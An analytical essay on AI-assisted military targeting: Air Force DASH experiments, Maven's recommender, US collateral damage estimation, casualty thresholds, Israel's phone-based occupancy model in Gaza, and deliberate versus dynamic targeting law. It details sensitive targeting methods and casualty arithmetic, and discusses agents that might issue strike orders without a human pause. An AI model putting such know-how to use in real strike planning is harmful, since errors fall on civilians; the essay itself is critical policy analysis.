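Maven's AI Asset Tasking Recommender ranks aircraft and other units for a strike. According to Sandboxx, the factors it weighs include the most suitable munition, what each aircraft is carrying and where friendly forces are. An analyst who clicked on the top candidate for each target in turn would be taking the best single match first, which destroyed 9.2 in the example when 10.2 was possible. The recommender may avoid this by considering all the waiting targets together, but the public demonstrations don't show whether it does. Ranking by time makes sense for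 a launcher that is about to leave, but it has a similar weakness because it could use up the only nearby aircraft that can destroy a bunker.

### The DASH experiments

The Air Force has published more about its pairing tests than the Army has. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) brings software companies and military staff together in Las Vegas for two weeks at a time. The programmers watch battle managers, the officers and airmen who direct aircraft and weapons, and build tools for one part of the battle managers' work. Staff then try the tools in simulated battles. In 2026, a related experiment called MASH linked several tools.

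| Experiment | Task | People alone | With software | Usable plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose weapons for targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | About 70% for one tool |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draw up a full course of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identify, choose weapons, plan | 50 to 60 minutes per task | 5 or 6 tasks in the same time | No published figure |

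The first DASH, in spring 2025, tested decision-making more generally. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports the Air Force's claim that staff worked seven times as fast, with errors on par with those of people.

DASH 2 was about pairing weapons with targets. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) describes tools that took in battlefield data and gave the battle manager a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons. The staff had to consider the weather, the risk to civilians and which aircraft were free. A strike could also need several things at once, such as a weapon on each of two aircraft, an intelligence plane and a data link. This makes pairing harder than in the basic assignment problem, where each weapon works alone.

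Officials' accounts of the speed-up differ widely. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) used Major General Robert Claude's figures, shown in the table, to calculate that the software was 400 times as fast per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said it was 16 times as fast. That would cut 16 minutes to one, so perhaps he was including the time people took to choose from the list. One airman put the human baseline at about 10 minutes.

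The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Reading 300 solutions at five seconds each would take 25 minutes, so the battle manager will look only at the top few, which the ranking effectively determines. If 70 per cent are valid, 90 of the 300 won't work. The Department of War says that changing one algorithm would have raised the valid share to more than 90 per cent for one tool.

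The mistakes were plausible. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a tool that picks an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. A battle manager could easily miss this if the aircraft, range and target all looked right. He blamed the two-week schedule, which seems fair, and expected later versions to include factors like cloud.

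In DASH 3, the best tool's plans were usable about twice as often as people's. This is the most striking of the comparisons, but the test had little to do with the staff's usual work. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) explains that the organisers deliberately gave mostly Air Force personnel an hour to solve unfamiliar problems involving ships, space and electronic warfare. Everyone had about 20 pages of background reading, and people forgot parts of it under pressure. The best tool's developers had cleaned up all the data for their program. Its 97 per cent rate of usable plans is also the best result from several tools, and it would be fairer to compare it with the best human team's.

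The briefing included spreadsheets of each weapon's chance of defeating a given target, so the tools started with the success chances that the assignment problem takes as given. The 97 per cent figure measures how well one tool used those numbers, but not whether they would be right in a war. The test also largely left out weather. Henley notes in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force article, that people added its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. "Viable and tactically valid" is also a lower standard than "best", and the plan that destroyed 9.2 would meet it.

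Ohlund said that none of the DASH 3 tools was ready for operational use and that drawing up courses of action was one of 13 steps in producing an executable plan. MASH combined tools from different companies to perform three functions. The first identified and categorised things in the incoming data, the second matched capabilities to them and the third produced courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that the Air Force was still analysing the results. The captain whose figures appear in the table was spending about ten minutes on each task with the tools, far longer than software needs to make a list, so people were probably still doing a good deal of reading and choosing. But if the first tool wrongly categorises a fishing boat as a missile boat, the second can match it with a weapon suited to a missile boat.

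The latest DASH took place in July 2026. Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (U.S. Air Force, 2026) describes tools to "automate target action recommendations" and quickly generate courses of action. In the scenarios, the rules of engagement changed while the crew was working. This is a useful test because a plan that was lawful when the program ranked it may be unlawful a minute later. The article doesn't report how fast the tools were or what share of their plans were usable, but it says the Air Force wants to move successful tools onto classified networks for real operations.

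### From recommendation to order

Pairing weapons with targets was natural to automate early because most of the inputs are numbers that a force already keeps. It knows where its guns are, how far they can shoot and how much ammunition they have, and it can measure on a test range what a shell does to a truck. Automatically identifying that truck in drone video took another few decades of work on computer vision. Another reason is that a poor match usually only wastes a munition, though the wrong bomb can kill people nearby.

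Software can also suggest weapons that staff have never used. A sergeant at DASH 2 told DefenseScoop that he would automatically think of a reconnaissance plane when a satellite might do the job without risking a crew. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. This is a good reason to give him a pairing tool, but it also means he may not recognize a bad suggestion when the equipment is unfamiliar.

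As long as the output is a recommendation, an officer can reject the match, the target or both. According to the Army, Firestorm also tasks the shooters. If a system like that issues orders without a pause, the contents of the target list matter a great deal, because the basic formula assigns a spare weapon, if there is one, to anything with a value above zero. Suppose a detector adds a grain trailer to the list as a possible launcher, with a value of 1. An officer who sees the trailer on a screen can delete it, but if orders are automatic, a spare gun fires at it, whether a person or a language-model agent called the pairing program.

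The danger is smaller if someone has already approved each target, because the software then chooses only how to carry out that person's decision. But the scene may have changed since the approval, and a bigger bomb may do harm the approver never considered. If the officer was supposed to approve the target when reading the recommendation, removing the pause means that no one approves it.

Firing every weapon together can also waste some of them. In the example, the best plan that commits both weapons together destroys an expected total of 10.2. The commander could instead send B at the launcher and wait for the result. If B succeeds, A goes to the radar, and if B fails, A goes to the launcher. This raises the expected total to about 11.7. It works only if both targets stay put and the damage report is right, but for fixed targets, waiting a few minutes brings a substantial gain.

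Pausing for an officer to check the software's list can still preserve most of the time saved. If the software makes a list in 8 seconds and the officer checks it for two minutes, the whole job takes a little over two minutes, more than seven times as fast as the 16 minutes people needed in DASH 2. Two minutes may be too long when a missile is incoming, and a commander may have to set the rules for firing before the attack begins.

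## Collateral damage estimates and casualty limits set in advance

Before an attack begins, a commander can set a *casualty threshold*, the number of expected civilian deaths up to which a given level of command may approve a strike without asking anyone more senior. Suppose the launcher is back in its farmyard and the family is at home. The *collateral damage estimate* is a forecast of the civilian deaths and damage that bombing the launcher would cause, say three deaths in the farmhouse. The *proportionality judgment* is the decision whether three deaths would be excessive for the advantage of destroying this launcher. If the threshold is five, an officer at that level can approve the strike herself, but she still has to decide whether three deaths are excessive, as they probably would be if the launcher were broken and empty.

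Judging proportionality is a legal duty. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks whose expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, the rule binds all parties to armed conflicts, and attacks are judged by an honest evaluation of what commanders knew when planning them, not by hindsight. The rule sets no number, unlike a casualty threshold, but Sari, in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule*, calls it an absolute ceiling on the civilian harm an attack may be expected to cause.

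### The American method, level by level

The main public source on how the US military estimates collateral damage is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). A classified version has since replaced it, so some details may have changed.

Even before anyone proposes a target, each regional command keeps a no-strike list of protected places. A school inside a military base is supposed to have its own entry. A protected place can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, and a commander may then approve an attack on it.

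For each proposed target, an analyst confirms that others have identified it and that it is a valid military target. She then draws a danger area around it, using a radius that allows for the weapon's effects and its likely aiming error. At the first three levels of the analysis, an unprotected person outside this area should have less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. If the area contains no civilian buildings or other protected objects, the estimate is "low" and the analysis normally stops. Otherwise she goes to the next level, which usually shrinks the area by restricting the weapon.

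| Level | What the analyst tries | What a "low" result allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The widest radius of any conventional American weapon | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | The widest radius of any guided weapon | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | The radius of one warhead and fuze | That warhead, with restrictions |
| 4 | A bomb that explodes underground or inside the target, and the strength of nearby buildings | That warhead, usually with a delayed fuze |
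| 5 | A count of expected casualties | A strike within the cut-off, perhaps only at certain hours |

Level 4 assumes that civilians are indoors. If an outdoor site such as a market lies within the level 3 danger area, the target needs a level 5 count even if a buried bomb would spare the buildings. Any target that serves both military and civilian purposes also needs a level 5 count.

The count at level 5 is a multiplication:

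expected casualties = (affected floor area ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The population figure comes from a table of building types in each region, with separate figures for day, night and special events. For people indoors, the casualty factor is 1 if any part of the building is in the inner half of the danger area, and 0.25 if only the outer half reaches it.

Say the farmhouse has two floors, each 50 feet by 30, for a total of 3,000 square feet, half of it within the danger area. With made-up densities of 2 people per 1,000 square feet by day, 4 at night and 20 during a wedding, the casualty estimates are 3, 6 and 30. If the cut-off is 5, the analyst can still call the estimate low by adding "day attack only" and ruling out the wedding. If the cut-off is 2, the estimate is high in all three cases. Under the 2015 rules, the strike would then need approval from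 the defense secretary or the president, unless they had delegated that power.

### What the estimate leaves out

According to a footnote in the instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. The estimate can't correct this error, because it is calculated on the assumption that the identification is right. It counts people inside a target that also has a civilian use as expected casualties, but ordinarily leaves out people inside a building recorded as purely military. If the school in Minab was listed as a naval building, the estimate could have left out every child inside.

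The Joint Chiefs of Staff also told commands to use images no more than 90 days old, or 180 days with a waiver. Planners reportedly used seven-year-old images for Minab.

The method does not count passing cars or pedestrians whose presence nobody can predict. It assumes weapons work properly, and it leaves out secondary explosions, such as those from stored ammunition. It isn't required for aircraft guns and rockets of up to 105 millimetres. When time is short, aircrew or a controller on the ground can make a simpler estimate by radio, which the instruction calls a "degraded mode".

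Two of these weaknesses affected an American strike in Mosul in March 2017, when the estimate missed both the civilians and the explosives inside the target building. Defense Daily reports that a bomb aimed at two snipers set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike didn't know the civilians were inside, after bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. The investigating officer concluded that the general would not have approved the strike had he known.

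Software suits this work, which is largely measuring distances and multiplying. The 2015 method could be done by hand or with an automated tool, and the Pentagon says a newer program, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine, has made the process more streamlined and automated. But the result still depends on how many people are thought to be in the building. Marc Garlasco, who worked on American targeting in Iraq in 2003, told Defense Daily that his team had used old census figures.

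Garlasco also said that in more than 20 years he had never seen the Pentagon compare predicted deaths with actual ones. A Pentagon spokesman replied that it was generally impractical to isolate a tool's effect on civilian casualties because so many other factors affect them. Those factors do make it hard to tell whether a tool reduces casualties, but they don't explain why the military can't check whether strikes predicted to kill three people usually do. Larry Lewis, who wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, said such checks were practical and necessary. Investigating even a random sample of strikes would show whether the estimates tend to be too low.

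### Why commanders wanted a number

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who ran a drone cell in 2001, traces the American casualty limits to the first night of the war in Afghanistan. A drone crew found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house. Gersten says the four people with Omar were bodyguards, but a military lawyer thought they might be civilians and refused permission, and Omar drove away. Some months later, Central Command held a conference to set limits in advance. If the limit was six and four people were present, for example, the commander could attack without another argument with the lawyers.

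According to Defense Daily, the limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but zero for most targets during much of Barack Obama's presidency. The limits also varied with the target. Gersten said the limit would have been 30 for a strike on Osama bin Laden, but was typically zero for one on a low-level commander.

Strikes above the limit went to a higher commander for what should have been a second judgment. Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then the head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15. He said that "100 times out of 100" Austin told him to do what he thought best. Gersten may have asked only when he had a strong case, but having to ask does little to restrain an officer whose requests are never refused.

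The Pentagon dropped these numbers from its method in 2018, saying they were neither effective nor useful. Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, disagreed, saying there was strong evidence that lower limits led to better outcomes for civilians. That is plausible, though a government that sets a low limit probably restrains its forces in other ways too. David Deptula, a retired general, argued that a limit of zero prolongs a war and gives a group like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. His argument is strongest for targets that won't reappear, because waiting a day does much less harm if a wanted man will be alone on the road tomorrow.

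### Israel's limits in Gaza

Israel's military divides strikes into four levels of risk, which allow no civilian deaths, up to 5, up to 10 or up to 20. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt, and the limit rarely reached 10. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, reports that an order issued at 1 p.m. on October 7, 2023, made 20 the standard limit. The order covered arms depots and rocket launchers as well as junior fighters. Mid-ranking officers needed permission from senior commanders only if the target was too close to a sensitive site such as a school.

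+972 Magazine's sources had earlier described limits that depended on a target's rank. They said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander. Kingsley independently found that senior commanders had knowingly approved a few strikes on Hamas leaders that each endangered more than 100 civilians.

The military tightened these rules within weeks. From November 5, officers needed special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians when attacking low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat to Israeli troops. By late January, they needed special permission for nearly all such strikes expected to kill civilians. But mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered 10 civilians or fewer, a higher limit than was usual before the war.

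### Estimating occupancy from phones

These limits were only as reliable as the estimates officers compared with them. The most careful method was to listen through a suspect's hacked phone and trace the phones of the building's other residents, which could take more than an hour. Officers often had no time for this when pursuing junior militants.

Instead, they routinely used a statistical model based on phone tracking in Gaza's 620 sectors, most of them a few city blocks in size. The model compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each sector with pre-war levels to estimate what share of residents remained. Officers then typically assumed that people had left each building at the same rate as the sector as a whole.

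In a hypothetical example, a building had 20 residents before the war. Phone towers in its sector used to detect 1,000 phones and now detect 250, so the model estimates that a quarter of the residents remain, which puts 5 people in the building. But half of the phones still in the sector are off because their owners can't charge them. Half the residents have actually stayed, including 10 in this building. A displaced family of 12, whose phones are also dead, has moved in. The building therefore holds 22 people, all civilians except the man the army wants to kill.

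An officer compares the estimate of 5 civilian deaths with the limit of 20 and approves the strike, but more than 20 civilians are actually present. Neither the limit of 10 nor the limit of 5 sometimes used in earlier wars would have stopped the strike, because the error is in the estimate. Even if the officer carefully judges whether the harm is excessive, she is weighing 5 deaths, and the record afterwards shows a strike well within the limit.

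A strike on November 16, 2023, resembles this case. The military said it was aiming at a tunnel, but it hit the Malaka family's house on the edge of Gaza City. Sixteen people had lived there before the war, but two surviving brothers said 52 were inside at the time of the strike. They counted at least 42 dead. Kingsley calculates that the model would have predicted only a handful of people, because most of the neighbourhood had left. Phone service had also failed across Gaza several hours earlier, so tracing the residents' phones one by one might have suggested that the house was empty.

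Estimates could also go out of date. Eight officers said that hours often passed between the assessment and the strike. In one case the gap was seven hours, and the bomb killed two women after the target had left.

Senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned the Israelis about the model from November 2023. Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to check for civilians with more drone surveillance, but internal assessments show that little changed for at least several weeks. Eleven officers said that the military rarely tried to count the civilian dead in its reviews after strikes, so it had almost no way to learn how accurate the model was. As with the American estimates, nobody systematically compared the forecasts with the results.

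### The military's reply

The Israeli military told The New York Times that its methods were lawful. It called the conflict unprecedented, citing the scale of the October 7 attack, Hamas's tunnels and efforts by Hamas fighters to hide among civilians. It said these conditions affected both its choice of targets and the precautions it could take. A senior officer said the leadership had changed the rules because it believed Israel faced an existential threat.

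The military also said that a panel was investigating hundreds of strikes, but it didn't answer the newspaper's questions about the phone model.

Hamas's conduct helps explain why so many targets had civilians nearby, but not why 20 civilian deaths was the right limit for a strike on a junior fighter at home. The military later lowered that limit while fighting the same enemy in the same places. It had told the Guardian that it did not judge proportionality by category. That statement is consistent with limits based on rank only if officers also weighed the proportionality of each strike below the limit.

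### Can a commander judge proportionality in advance?

The case for letting the limit settle the matter has four steps.

1. Targets of one kind, such as junior militants, offer about the same military advantage.
2. A senior commander, advised by lawyers, can decide beforehand how many civilian deaths would be excessive for that advantage.
3. Officers can estimate the deaths from each strike well enough to compare them with his number.
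4. So any strike below the number is proportionate, and nobody needs to weigh it again.

The easiest assumption to doubt is that similar targets are worth about the same. A junior militant about to fire a rocket is a more important target than one asleep at home, and Israel recognised this in its order of November 5, which treated militants who posed an immediate threat differently. A label like "launcher" also doesn't show whether the launcher has any missiles left.

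Setting the limit in advance gives the commander time to think and take legal advice, and it restrains officers who would otherwise accept more deaths. That mattered in October 2023, when five senior officers described the mood in the Israeli military with a slang phrase for attacking without restraint. But a limit on deaths leaves out much of the harm that the legal rule covers, including injuries and destroyed homes. *Collateral Kids* argues that the law gives extra weight to children's lives. If that is right, five deaths in a family home and five in an office may call for different judgments even when the targets are equally valuable.

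Good estimates are a practical requirement that an army could meet in some places. A drone that has watched a remote farmhouse for two days may give a reliable count of the people there, but the phone model in Gaza did not produce reliable estimates.

Even if all of this held, a limit of 20 for junior militants can't mean that 19 civilian deaths are acceptable for every one of them, or that officers may ignore a chance to attack a militant when he is alone. The law separately requires feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, adds that forces must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it will break the proportionality rule. Someone therefore has to keep watching the house after the attack is approved.

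The Jerusalem Center for Security and Foreign Affairs, an Israeli think tank, defends an "administrative model" of proportionality, based on whether commanders asked the right questions and made checks. It concluded that Israeli commanders had followed this model in an earlier Gaza operation, partly because lawyers advised on specific targets. This is a good argument for preparing the judgment in advance, but it relies on people examining individual targets, and a general limit lets them skip that step.

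A casualty limit is easier to defend as a restriction on who may approve a strike. An officer would still have to weigh the harm of a strike whose expected deaths fell within her limit, and would have to ask somebody else to approve anything above it. A lower limit leaves less to her judgment. If the limit is zero, she has no expected deaths to weigh, although there may still be injuries or damage.

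The distinction matters more once the stages are linked. Software can instantly check that an estimate of 5 is below a limit of 20. If an army treats that comparison as the proportionality judgment, it can automate the approval and believe that it has kept the legal check. If the limit only determines who makes the judgment, software can send the file to the right officer, but she still needs time to read it.

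### A thousand strikes within the limit

Limits on single strikes also don't cap total civilian deaths. If 1,000 strikes each have an estimate of 5 civilian deaths, every one is far below a limit of 20, but together they are expected to kill 5,000 civilians. No officer who approved one of them had to decide whether 5,000 deaths were acceptable. And if the estimates miss half the people in every building because their phones are dead, the true expectation is 10,000. These errors don't cancel out across strikes, because every estimate is too low.

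Military advantage also adds up over a campaign, since 1,000 strikes may kill 1,000 militants, but it may not grow at the same rate as civilian harm. Hamas can replace some of its junior fighters, so the thousandth death may weaken it less than the first, while wounded civilians become harder to treat as hospitals fill up. Weighing each strike separately would miss both changes unless someone updated the value of the targets during the campaign.

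Israel briefly limited the total number of civilians its strikes in Gaza could endanger each day. An order at 10:50 p.m. on October 8 set the limit at 500, which military officials described as a precaution to cap the number of strikes. The military removed the limit two days later. At the average rate of about 430 targets a day in the war's first 35 days, the daily limit would have allowed strikes to endanger just over one civilian per target, while the limit of 20 per strike would have allowed 8,600 a day.

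Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told The New York Times that mid-ranking officers might have misread the 500 as a quota to fill. A commander could reduce that risk by pausing strikes at 500 until someone senior has reviewed the total. That review would need counts of actual deaths, because adding up the original estimates would repeat their errors.

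## Deliberate and dynamic targeting

An analyst can work through a collateral damage estimate level by level, or a controller on the ground can give a rougher one by radio. The choice depends largely on when the target is found. In American doctrine, *deliberate targeting* means attacking known targets that staff planned and scheduled in advance. *Dynamic targeting* means attacking targets that staff found, or that changed, too late to include in the schedule. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide each category in two.

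- *Scheduled* (deliberate): the attack has a set time. Aircraft will bomb a bridge at 2 a.m. on Thursday.
- *On-call* (deliberate): the attack has a plan but no set time. A crew waits for a launcher to leave its tunnel.
- *Unscheduled* (dynamic): staff knew about the target but left it out of the current plan, perhaps because it ranked too low, and then something changed.
- *Unanticipated* (dynamic): nobody knew about the target, such as the launcher in the farmyard.

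Deliberate and dynamic targeting differ in timing, not in the type of target. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* calls it a mistake to associate deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* dropped the older names, "planned" and "immediate", when it replaced the 2002 edition. The older names may have been better, because "deliberate" suggests careful thought about the target, which scheduling doesn't guarantee.

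### What more time buys

| Check | With days to spare | With minutes to spare |
|---|---|---|
| What the target is | Analysts, often from several agencies, build a file | A small cell confirms what its sensors show |
| Gaps in the intelligence | Analysts request new images or reports | Staff use or divert whatever sensors are nearby |
| The law | Lawyers advise throughout the planning | A lawyer on duty advises before approval |
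| Civilian harm | An analyst works through the full estimate | The same, or a simpler estimate by radio |
| Approval | A commander reviews a whole list | Whoever holds the delegated authority decides on one target |

The U.S. Air Force maintains that deliberate and dynamic targeting differ in the timing of their steps but not in their substance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say only that the same general standards of rigour apply, and that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail when they attack it. Outsiders can't tell exactly how much less, because the detailed procedures, in ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), are restricted.

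Commanders accept less information about some targets because those targets will escape or do harm before anyone can gather more. The manual's examples are a ship carrying weapons of mass destruction towards American forces and an enemy leader whom analysts have just located. The overall commander can designate such a target as "time-sensitive" and accept a higher risk, including to civilians, after weighing it against the danger of not striking that target. In a limited operation, the same risk may call for slower and more detailed coordination.

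One advantage of dynamic targeting is that someone is usually watching the target at the time, whereas a deliberate target may have an extensive file but no one watching it.

### The 72-hour cycle

Deliberate targeting for air attacks follows a timetable. An *air tasking order* sets out a day's flights, with their targets, aircraft, refuelling, call signs and radio frequencies. Staff normally start work on it 72 hours before that day begins. Each target needs a suitable weapon and an aircraft to carry it, and the aircraft needs a crew, a tanker and perhaps an escort. Because each order takes more than a day to work through, five are usually in progress at once, from one at the guidance stage to one whose results analysts are assessing.

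The CSET study *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) examines this cycle for work that decision-support software could take over.

| Stage | Hours before the flying day | What software could do |
|---|---|---|
| Set objectives | 72 to 60 | Outside the study |
| Develop and rank targets | 60 to 36 | Replace spreadsheets and slides with one current list |
| Choose weapons, assign aircraft | 48 to 18 | Gather data for the people choosing weapons; work out the flight schedule |
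| Write and send the order | 18 to 12 | Draft the documents for people to approve |

By one firsthand account, General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, was repeatedly frustrated by this timetable. A couple of dozen known targets would suddenly become urgent, and he would have to wait three or four days to hit them. Dynamic targeting couldn't handle that many, because planners hold back only a few aircraft for it. The target list locks 36 hours before the flying day, and adding one target after that can mean moving aircraft and tankers throughout the plan.

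The authors compare the scheduling to what parcel companies do every day, and think software could cut the time it takes from 12–18 hours to a few hours, including human review. They don't expect software to choose weapons reliably. The system they propose doesn't exist yet, so they base their estimates on the parcel companies and on the 18th Airborne Corps' experience with Maven.

A shorter cycle could make strikes safer by leaving less time for families to move into a building after it was ranked. If planners lock the target list 36 hours before a 24-hour flying day, aircraft hit listed targets 36 to 60 hours after the lock. Locking the list 20 hours ahead would reduce that gap to between 20 and 44 hours. A single list would also prevent a mistake the paper describes, in which staff move a target to the no-strike list but someone else works from an old copy.

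The paper also warns that leaders who see software finish its part in minutes may underestimate how many people and how much time the difficult judgments still need. Officers may stop double-checking because they assume that the system "already cross-checks everything". The software can also be wrong while reporting high confidence. The paper concludes that the effect on civilians will largely depend on how well leaders implement the tools and how well people oversee them.

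It matters which hours a force removes from the targeting process. Matching tankers to bombers yields no information about who is inside a building, so a force loses nothing by doing it faster. A new satellite image does provide some information, but software can't make it arrive sooner. An image that takes 20 hours to arrive fits within the present 24-hour stage for developing targets, but if that stage shrinks to six hours, planners will have to either hold the target back or go ahead without the image.

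### Fast lists and ready-made options

Software makes a target's place on the schedule a less reliable sign that someone checked it carefully. Staff can now list a thousand targets in the days before a war. Every entry counts as deliberate because it is in the plan, even if a person looked at it for only a few minutes. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes this as trading deliberation for speed.

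The commander may not notice the trade-off, because she sees only the targets the workflow left on the list, like the officer who saw only 20 of 2,000 vehicles. War on the Rocks (2026) calls this the "triage trap" and attributes it more to institutions that reward tempo than to software. This seems right, since a command could use the same software to prepare 50 targets thoroughly.

Dynamic targets increasingly come with existing documentation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise doing as much coordination and decision-making as possible in advance, and software makes the results easy to reuse. Suppose a drone spots a truck beside a farmhouse, and the farmhouse is already in the database as a suspected weapons store. The program attaches the building's record, a collateral damage estimate from last spring and the weapon planners chose then. The officer sees a file that looks complete, although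 nobody has examined the truck. Language-model agents, which the Pentagon is developing in a project called Agent Network, might one day assemble such a file without anyone asking for it.

The old estimate could be wrong for a strike tonight. In the earlier farmhouse example, the analyst expected three deaths by day and six by night, so she restricted the strike to daytime. If the program copies the estimate of three but not the restriction, an officer with a cut-off of five deaths will approve a night strike that the officer should have refused or sent to someone more senior.

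In American doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff encourage commanders to automate targeting where they can, but consider rapidly changing information a poor candidate for automation. Their example is a program that pulls in weather data automatically. The user may not know how reliable the data are or whether a forecaster has looked at them, and may take a risk based on an expired forecast. Information about how many people are in a house can become outdated even faster.

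### A building and a man

The school in Minab was a fixed site that analysts had listed years earlier and that missiles hit within hours of the war's start. Striking such a site is deliberate targeting by any definition. Georgia Tech (2026) attributes the American performance in Iran to decades of work on gathering intelligence, analysing targets and assessing damage. That may well be true of the process, but a building can stay in a database for years without anyone examining it for more than a few minutes.

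The Joint Chiefs of Staff want planned targets to go through the find-to-assess steps too, as a last check to confirm the earlier decisions or cancel the attack. NATO countries don't all interpret this the same way. In a reservation to NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), Italy holds that only dynamic targets are always positively identified during the execution phase. On that reading, planners could identify a listed building well before the day of the attack. A cruise missile has no crew to notice a playground, so if nobody is watching the site through a sensor, the last human check is whatever checking staff did before launch. Such a target can get as little attention as a dynamic target, even though the information about it is as old as for a deliberate one.

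Some strikes combine deliberate planning with dynamic timing. An aircraft may attack a man when his phone reaches home, months after analysts listed him, as officers described with the location alerts in Gaza. U.S. Air Force doctrine gives the similar example of a building that forces watch but that becomes a target only when an important person arrives, at which point staff can schedule an on-call mission.

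The danger is that one approval seems to cover everything. Months ago, analysts could judge whether the man was a fighter, but not whether he would be holding the phone tonight or whether his sister's children would be staying at the address. Those last two facts need to be checked just before the strike, but the officer who gets the alert sees a name, an address and a weapon that others have already accepted.

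The usual excuse for a quick check, that the target may soon be gone, is also weaker than it looks. A man who sleeps in a different house every night may be a fleeting target, but one who comes home every evening will probably be back tomorrow. The alert makes his ordinary habit look like a rare chance. A force could counter this by giving each fact in a file an expiry time, perhaps 90 days for a building's use and an hour for who is inside. The software could then be set not to show the file as complete until someone had renewed the expired facts.

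### When the attacker creates the hurry

How much checking the law of war requires depends on what is feasible, which states generally understand to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military circumstances. An officer with two days can order a new image and ask a second analyst to read it. The law doesn't require these steps when they aren't feasible, as is often the case when she has only two minutes.

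But an officer can be short of time for different reasons. A launcher about to fire leaves her two minutes whatever her own side does. Suppose instead that software proposes 600 targets for one day, and that the staff have 100 working hours to check them. They could spend an hour on each of 100 targets, but the commander decides to strike all 600, so each gets ten minutes. The argument that she can't plead lack of time goes like this:

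1. The duty binds everyone who plans or decides on an attack, including the commander who sets the pace.
2. She could have struck 100 targets that day and left the others for later.
3. An hour's check was therefore feasible for every target, and she chose not to allow it.

The treaty supports the first step, since it addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The second is harder to support because the commander may reply that she had to hit everything at once, before the enemy could scatter or shoot back. Military needs do count in deciding what is feasible, but her reply has to hold for the specific target. Waiting a day to strike an air-defence radar could get a pilot killed, while waiting a day to strike a storage building would usually matter little. The need for surprise on the first day also doesn't justify having left a site unchecked for the previous five years.

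Lack of time therefore seems a good reason when the enemy imposes it, but not when the attacker rushes a strike that could have been made later. This distinction isn't explicit in the treaty, and a court might give commanders more latitude. Nor does the argument blame the officer at the end of the process, who may have done everything possible in ten minutes even if her command did not do all it could.

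Better software can make the duty more demanding. If software can compare a target's file with a public map in one second, an officer can hardly say she had no time to check. HCSS's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from a think tank in The Hague, focuses on the risks of these tools but accepts that they can sometimes help prevent violations. A force that buys such a tool and switches it off to save time would be in a worse legal position than one that never had it.

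### Careful checks at high speed

Supporters of these systems can argue that if software searches in seconds what analysts would need days to read, a dynamic target could get checks as good as a deliberate one's. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a June 2025 demonstration of a Palantir application that the US Air Force uses. The application's optional AI tools scan loosely organised data for signs of civilians near a target. People find this data extremely hard to use by hand because there is so much of it and the targeting cycle moves so fast.

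This could be a large improvement, especially for unanticipated targets, because staff start with almost no information about them. But a demonstration shows only that the program can find something, not how often it misses a family that doesn't appear in the data, or whether an officer with two minutes to decide acts on what it finds.

A force could test the claim with, say, 200 realistic cases, 40 of which contain civilians or a misidentified target. One team would have two days for each case, a second would have ten minutes, and a third would have ten minutes and the software. Suppose the slow team catches 32 of the 40 problems and the fast team without software catches 16. The team with software would nearly match the slow team if it caught 30, but would close only a quarter of the gap if it caught 20. The organisers would also have to count false alarms, because officers will soon ignore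 a program that warns them about almost every target.

Records from real operations would also be needed. The most useful records would show how often a software warning led someone to cancel or change a dynamic strike, and whether later investigations found fewer unexpected civilian deaths in strikes with the extra check than in similar strikes without it. A count of completed checks would be much weaker evidence, since a program can complete a check against an out-of-date file in a fraction of a second.

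## Language-model agents that run the targeting workflow

Detectors, pairing programs and collateral damage tools each do one job, and a person or a fixed rule decides which one runs next. A language-model agent can make that decision instead.

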